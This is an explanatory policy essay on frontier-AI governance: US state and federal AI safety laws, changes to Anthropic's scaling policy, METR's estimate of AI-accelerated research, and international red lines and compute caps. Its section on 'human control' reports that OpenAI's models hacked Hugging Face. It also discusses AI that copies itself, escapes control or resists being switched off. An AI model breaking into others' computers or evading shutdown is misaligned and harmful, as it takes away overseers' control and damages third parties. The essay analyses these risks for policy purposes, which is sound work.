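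There is too little evidence from enforcement to settle much of this argument yet. Only California's law was in force in 2026, and the state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which will leave out company names, are due in January 2027. A low number of reported incidents could mean that models were safe, that developers failed to report, or that the law's definition of an incident excluded most of what went wrong.

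### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws with a federal one, and the Trump administration wants a single national framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois acted despite the administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the administration's proposal as dividing authority between Washington and the states rather than as an all-encompassing AI statute.

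In June 2026, OpenAI published a different plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which accepts that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write the approach of the three state laws into federal law.

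Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill covering transparency, oversight and incident reporting. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Fortune, 2026), an opinion article by a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, described the preemption dispute as still under negotiation in August.

The states have prepared for a federal law that doesn't override theirs. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by complying with a federal requirement that is at least as strict. Illinois extends this to risk mitigation and audits, so complying with a federal law that didn't require independent audits would not be enough in Illinois.

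While Congress negotiated, the administration was already restricting some releases. ARI reports that in June the administration effectively limited the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and that by August it was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't plan around unpublished criteria, whereas they can at least argue in court about what "reasonable care" means.

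ARI would put such powers into a statute. Named senior officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Deciding whether a model was dangerous would still require judgment under a standard, but the list of officials and the deadline would be rules limiting who could issue an order and how long it could last.

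If Congress copied the three state laws and prohibited stricter ones, developers would have one set of reporting duties, but no state could add a requirement that developers' frameworks be adequate. Under ARI's plan, a developer that complied with the federal law would also satisfy any state requirement that was no more demanding, and states could still require more. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

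## Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks well before California required them. Each framework sets capability thresholds. If tests show that a new model has one of the dangerous abilities listed in the framework, or comes close, the company adds certain safeguards. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

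Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes safeguards for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

A company threshold is typically a standard that triggers a rule. The response to crossing it can be a rule because the company settles it beforehand, but deciding whether a model has crossed it usually takes judgment. If a model scores 80 percent on a virology exam, staff still have to decide whether it could help somebody in a real laboratory, and how much help is "significant". The company makes this judgment itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say.

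### How Anthropic's policy changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

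Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026) includes some small breaches that the company admitted in October 2024. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also promised a sixfold buffer between its models and the next threshold, but its tests in one area weren't designed to confirm that buffer. It then rewrote the policy with fewer details. The table shows the main revisions up to the one that ended the commitment to pause.

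| Date | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A general argument that models are far from a threshold replaces tests chosen in advance. The testing interval grows from three months to six. Descriptions of the required result replace detailed lists of safeguards. | The best tests changed too often to fix in advance, and frequent deadlines left less time to improve them |
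| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs. Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching it. | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | The main danger at this level came from large numbers of users, not from theft by a few employees |
| February 2026 | Drops the unilateral commitment to pause. Separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. | One company's pause might not make the world safer, and the highest safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone |

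The 2024 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mostly replaced rules with standards. Checking whether a test was three days late takes no judgment, but people can disagree about whether a company has argued well enough that its model is safe. Anthropic retained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it now had more say over what was adequate.

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Another of its thresholds covers models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

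Two weeks later, Anthropic published the rewritten policy. It still describes what the whole industry should do at each threshold, but Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had not acted as it had hoped. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its commitments by defining the higher levels so that they were easy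 to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay development, with conditions. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and it acknowledged that it will often lack the information to be sure.

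Later revisions in 2026 were smaller. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company can. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gave someone other than the chief executive slightly more control, but Anthropic's board still approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust.

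### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the current policy provides two ways to meet it. Anthropic could build a model able to replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" that progress in AI capabilities had doubled in speed, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

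Anthropic attributed the decision to its forecasts for future models and the general speed of its progress, not to anything it had seen in its current models. The day before, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

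A threshold that takes expectations into account can be triggered sooner than one based on results. Like bank capital, benchmark scores are a lagging indicator, because they rise only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic didn't disclose which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more, but it did not announce a pause. At this threshold, its own plans call for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much harder to meet. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models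 to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic had not promised to meet that test unilaterally.

Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay would probably not apply either. Even if Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model, the commitment applies only if it also has clear evidence that no rival is close, and OpenAI has unreleased models of its own. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to provide required safeguards if AI research accelerated dramatically, and to stop if it couldn't. Dropping the requirement to pause therefore made a practical difference within the year, unless Anthropic could have provided those safeguards in time.

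### What METR found

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff from METR, an evaluation organization, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

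The interval includes values above and below 2, so it doesn't establish whether the doubling threshold has been met. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's comparison also differs slightly from the one in the policy, which measures progress against what Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI. A numerical threshold is a bright-line rule only if people can measure the quantity accurately enough to apply it, and here they can't distinguish 1.9 from 2.

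The other parts of the threshold were easier to satisfy. A share of 80 percent is plausibly "substantial", even if the figure is a guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low,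 but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting separately on METR's later assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The public can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for a company worried about the speed of AI research, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's conclusions. METR has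 shown some independence. In May it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey (METR (2026)).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level, and the framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

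The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match competitors, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

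Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one, then prepares a response. In February 2025 the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite therefore moved Anthropic closer to a position Google DeepMind had already taken.

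The three companies have set very different thresholds for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. In 2025, one of OpenAI's tests for Critical, its highest level, was an improvement equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind referred to progress "substantially" faster than in the past, without giving a number. If all three companies doubled their pace, Anthropic would have met its threshold, OpenAI would be well short of that test, and Google DeepMind would have to judge whether the increase was substantial.

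### Correction or erosion

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI that Anthropic itself warns could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organizers cited the commitments to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

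Anthropic explained the February rewrite at length on the day it took effect, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word fits the November decision better, because Zinner found no announcement of that decision apart from the securities filing.

The critics' main argument is that Anthropic gave up its limits when they began to matter. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which turned out to be affordable, but dropped its commitment to pause when the next safeguards looked expensive or impossible, which is when such a commitment would be useful. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again.

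Anthropic's defenders think the early thresholds were guesses, because in 2023 models were essentially chatbots and nobody knew how to measure whether one could help build a weapon. A board member defended the more flexible policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

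These are separate arguments, and the first is stronger. Difficulty in measuring danger is a good reason to change a test, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should stop promising to pause if a better test shows that a model is dangerous. To justify that, the defenders need the second argument, that pausing alone would achieve nothing. Suppose three similar developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from three points to two, unless the other two become more dangerous. They might, if they hired its researchers or lost the benefit of its safety work, but their combined risk would have to rise by a full point to cancel the reduction. Anthropic has argued that a pause could make other developers more dangerous, but it hasn't estimated by how much.

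The direction of the revisions is better evidence than their timing for choosing between the two readings. A company would change its limits as its models approached them whether it was abandoning those limits or had just discovered that its tests didn't work. But a company correcting mistakes should sometimes tighten a limit that proves too loose, even when doing so is burdensome. Anthropic has added thresholds and outside review, but it has also removed its most burdensome promise.

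Anthropic meeting its new public goals is weaker evidence. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. That is useful work, but Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve and graded the result itself. If it delayed a release for months because it had missed a goal, that would be much better evidence that the goals constrain it. It would also be much better evidence if outsiders who had seen the redacted material found that the old thresholds would have stopped harmless models.

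Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework includes a measurable pace at which Anthropic itself would slow down, the February rewrite will look more like a correction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the framework will include one. He read the company's October filing as ruling out most slowing unless the rest of the industry slows too.

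## Lines that rivals can agree on and check

Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause partly because a single company's pause might achieve little while its rivals carried on. Seven months later, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the pace should slow to give work on safety time to catch up, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". OpenAI also wants to slow the pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Even if all the rivals want to slow down, they must agree on where to stop, and each must be able to check whether the others have stopped.

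The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time and could not talk. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station was conspicuous, so each person expected the other to think of it, whether or not it was the best place to meet. Schelling called such answers focal points.

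He applied the idea to war. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas on each other's armies in the Second World War, although they never negotiated a limit during the war. If they had allowed a little gas, each army would have had to decide how much was a little, and the other would have had to guess whether a shell broke the limit. A rule of "no gas" was easy to think of, and a soldier could tell when the enemy had broken it.

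A focal point for AI might be a round number that legislators already use, such as 10^26 operations of training compute. It can work if each side expects the other to stop there, even if another number would be better.

### Two developers who would slow down together

Suppose two developers would each gain $3 billion over the next year if both slowed down, counting the benefit of a safer world, and $1 billion if both raced. A developer that secretly raced while the other slowed down would gain $5 billion. If the other noticed in time, it would race too, and each would gain $1 billion.

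Let d be the chance that the rival notices cheating, and f the chance that it wrongly suspects an honest developer and starts to race. In billions of dollars, cheating is worth 5 − 4d on average and honesty is worth 3 − 2f. Honesty is therefore worth more only when

2d − f > 1.

Even if the rival never suspects an honest developer, it has to catch more than half of all cheating. The table compares a numerical limit with a promise of "adequate safety", using invented figures.

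| Promise | When the rival starts to race | d | f | Value of cheating | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical limit, with inspectors | After any breach they report | 80% | 5% | $1.8bn | $2.9bn |
| "Adequate safety" | Whenever it disapproves | 80% | 70% | $1.8bn | $1.6bn |
| "Adequate safety" | Only after flagrant carelessness | 30% | 5% | $3.8bn | $2.9bn |

Under the vague promise, the developers honestly disagree about how much testing is adequate, so each often disapproves of what the other does in good faith. If they react every time, they punish honest developers too, but if they react only to flagrant cases, cheaters usually go unpunished. Either way, both will foresee this and refuse to slow down. Better inspectors wouldn't help much, because each developer could know exactly which tests the other had run and still disagree about whether they were enough. A referee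 whom both trusted could settle the question, but rival governments seldom accept one.

Even when a limit is numerical, somebody has to measure compliance. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours, user, model and data for every job their chips run, then publish how they divide their computing. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66 percent of a company's computing normally and 20 percent during a slowdown. They consider the basic method too weak against companies that try to cheat, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Auditors would still have to decide which research counts as making models more capable, since an engineer who writes a harder safety test may also have written a useful training task.

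Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a similar breakdown of computing, along with how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations check these figures and to give them access comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

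A rival would then have to rely on what the evaluators were free to publish. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. A numerical limit suits this arrangement because an inspector can report whether a company is over the limit without revealing how it trains its models. Anyone who judges the company's safety "adequate" has to give reasons, which may reveal trade secrets.

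### What outsiders could check

The most measurable international proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would cap the compute used in training. Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, it would verify the cap by tracking AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the AI race as a coordination problem, in which nobody wants a superhuman machine that goes rogue but more capable AI brings real benefits. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed banning development above an agreed amount of compute.

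Inspectors can count chips, and a large data center is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. The MIRI draft also bans some research, which is much harder to observe, since a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. Miotti's treaty would protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that kind of breach.

More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025 for governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The call offered only examples and left the choice of prohibitions to governments (Gizmodo, *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*). The table sorts some of these examples, as described by Gizmodo, Blog Watch's *AI red lines* and *'Red Lines' call to regulate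 AI could complicate enterprise compliance*.

| Suggested prohibition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| AI that deceives people into thinking it is human | A tester can talk to it and ask |
| AI that people can't switch off immediately if they lose control of it | A drill shows whether a cooperative model stops, but not whether an escaped one would |
| AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorization | An unauthorized copy is good evidence, but "significantly" takes judgment and a manager could authorize everything in advance |
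| AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Test results, though each side may test differently |
| AI in nuclear command and control | Almost nothing without access to another country's military secrets |

The prohibition on posing as a human would be the easiest to check, but it would do the least to prevent a catastrophe. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), would require developers to demonstrate "convincingly" that their systems won't cross the lines, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This works like a presumption against the developer, so rivals wouldn't have to discover a breach themselves. They would still have to agree on what counts as convincing.

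Britain hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it will seek this agreement before introducing an AI law of its own. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
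- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Other countries could check whether an inspector got in or a report arrived. "Quick" could easily become a specific deadline, since a British cybersecurity bill already requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But it is hard to think of a fact that would prove a country had broken the promise about public confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December, so the Compact may become more precise.

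The American and Chinese leaders were much vaguer when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

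China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi asks the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. That sentence doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

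In September, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. That earlier promise was easier to check, because either government can find out whether the channel works by using it.

In Geneva on November 21, a UN weapons conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries did not commit to binding rules. The conference works by consensus among the convention's 128 countries, so any one of them can block a text. Seven countries wanted to start negotiating a rulebook but failed. So far, anyone can check only whether the countries meet their deadline.

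### What would violate "human control"

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for "a line in the sand" and proposed that humans must always retain control over AI systems. To use this as a line, people have to know what fact would put a developer or country on the wrong side of it.

If control means that a model always does what its developer intends, every developer has already crossed the line. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring this. Under a weaker definition, which requires only that somebody can switch the model off, nearly every developer will say it complies, and a rival may learn that one doesn't only after a model has escaped.

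More specific definitions would give rivals something to look for. For example, an agreement could ban models from copying themselves to computers their developer doesn't control, and require them to stop within five minutes of an order. An outsider might discover a copy, and an inspector could time how long a model takes to stop. OpenAI's models would probably have violated a similar ban on breaking into other companies' computers when they hacked Hugging Face, even though nobody died.

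It would be harder to limit how much of a company's research AI may do. Faisal reports Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 percent of its research and development. A limit of 50 percent would be precise, but whether a company met it would depend on how the company decided which projects AI had led.

The military version of the promise is even harder to verify. Suppose a commander spends thirty seconds approving 200 targets that a model chose. A human is involved but exercises hardly any judgment. The other country's satellite images would show the same missiles whether the commander had studied every target or never looked at the list. Records inside the command system could show the difference, but no military is likely to open them to a rival.

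### Why governments may start with vague words

A vague agreement may be the only one available, because almost any precise limit would favor one side. A limit on the size of training runs would let the country that is behind catch up, while a limit on each country's chips would preserve the leader's advantage. The phrase "human control" favors neither country. Bessent insisted American companies must keep their lead, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump had also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

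Governments sometimes agree on a general promise first and add numerical limits later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but didn't limit any chemical. Two months later, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol set a timetable for halving production of the main chemicals responsible. The convention had already given countries that rejected limits in 1985 a forum in which to negotiate them.

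Other vague agreements have done less well. The 1992 climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Five years later the Kyoto Protocol set numerical targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and global emissions kept rising. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but kept running a huge secret weapons program. That program was illegal on any reading of the treaty, so the lack of inspections probably mattered more than the vague wording.

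Delay is a bigger drawback for AI than it was for the ozone layer. If governments signed the Manchester Compact in 2027 and took two years to add limits, a developer that releases four models a year would release eight more in the meantime.

### When the line is easy to check but wrong

Rivals may also choose a limit because they can check it, even though it misses much of the danger. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers for long-range missiles, partly because spy satellites could count the silos. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries could comply while putting several on each missile. By the end of the decade, each had added thousands of warheads.

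More efficient training could do the same to a compute cap, because each permitted run would produce a more capable model. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the commenter backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make better training methods public, assuming that inspectors watched every group of chips large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects must be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. A third replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods.

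A secret project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 if better methods cut the compute required to a third, and about 1,100 after another such improvement. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to watch many more small clusters, most of them harmless. The limits on pretraining loss that Kaplan examined would account for efficiency gains, but satellites can't measure loss, so rivals would need inspectors inside each other's companies.

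Each change to the cap would also need a new agreement, and the new number might not be an obvious choice. Two governments might settle on 10^26 because both have seen it in existing laws. They would have much less reason to settle on 3.3 × 10^25, and one might prefer 5 × 10^25 because it had a model just below that.
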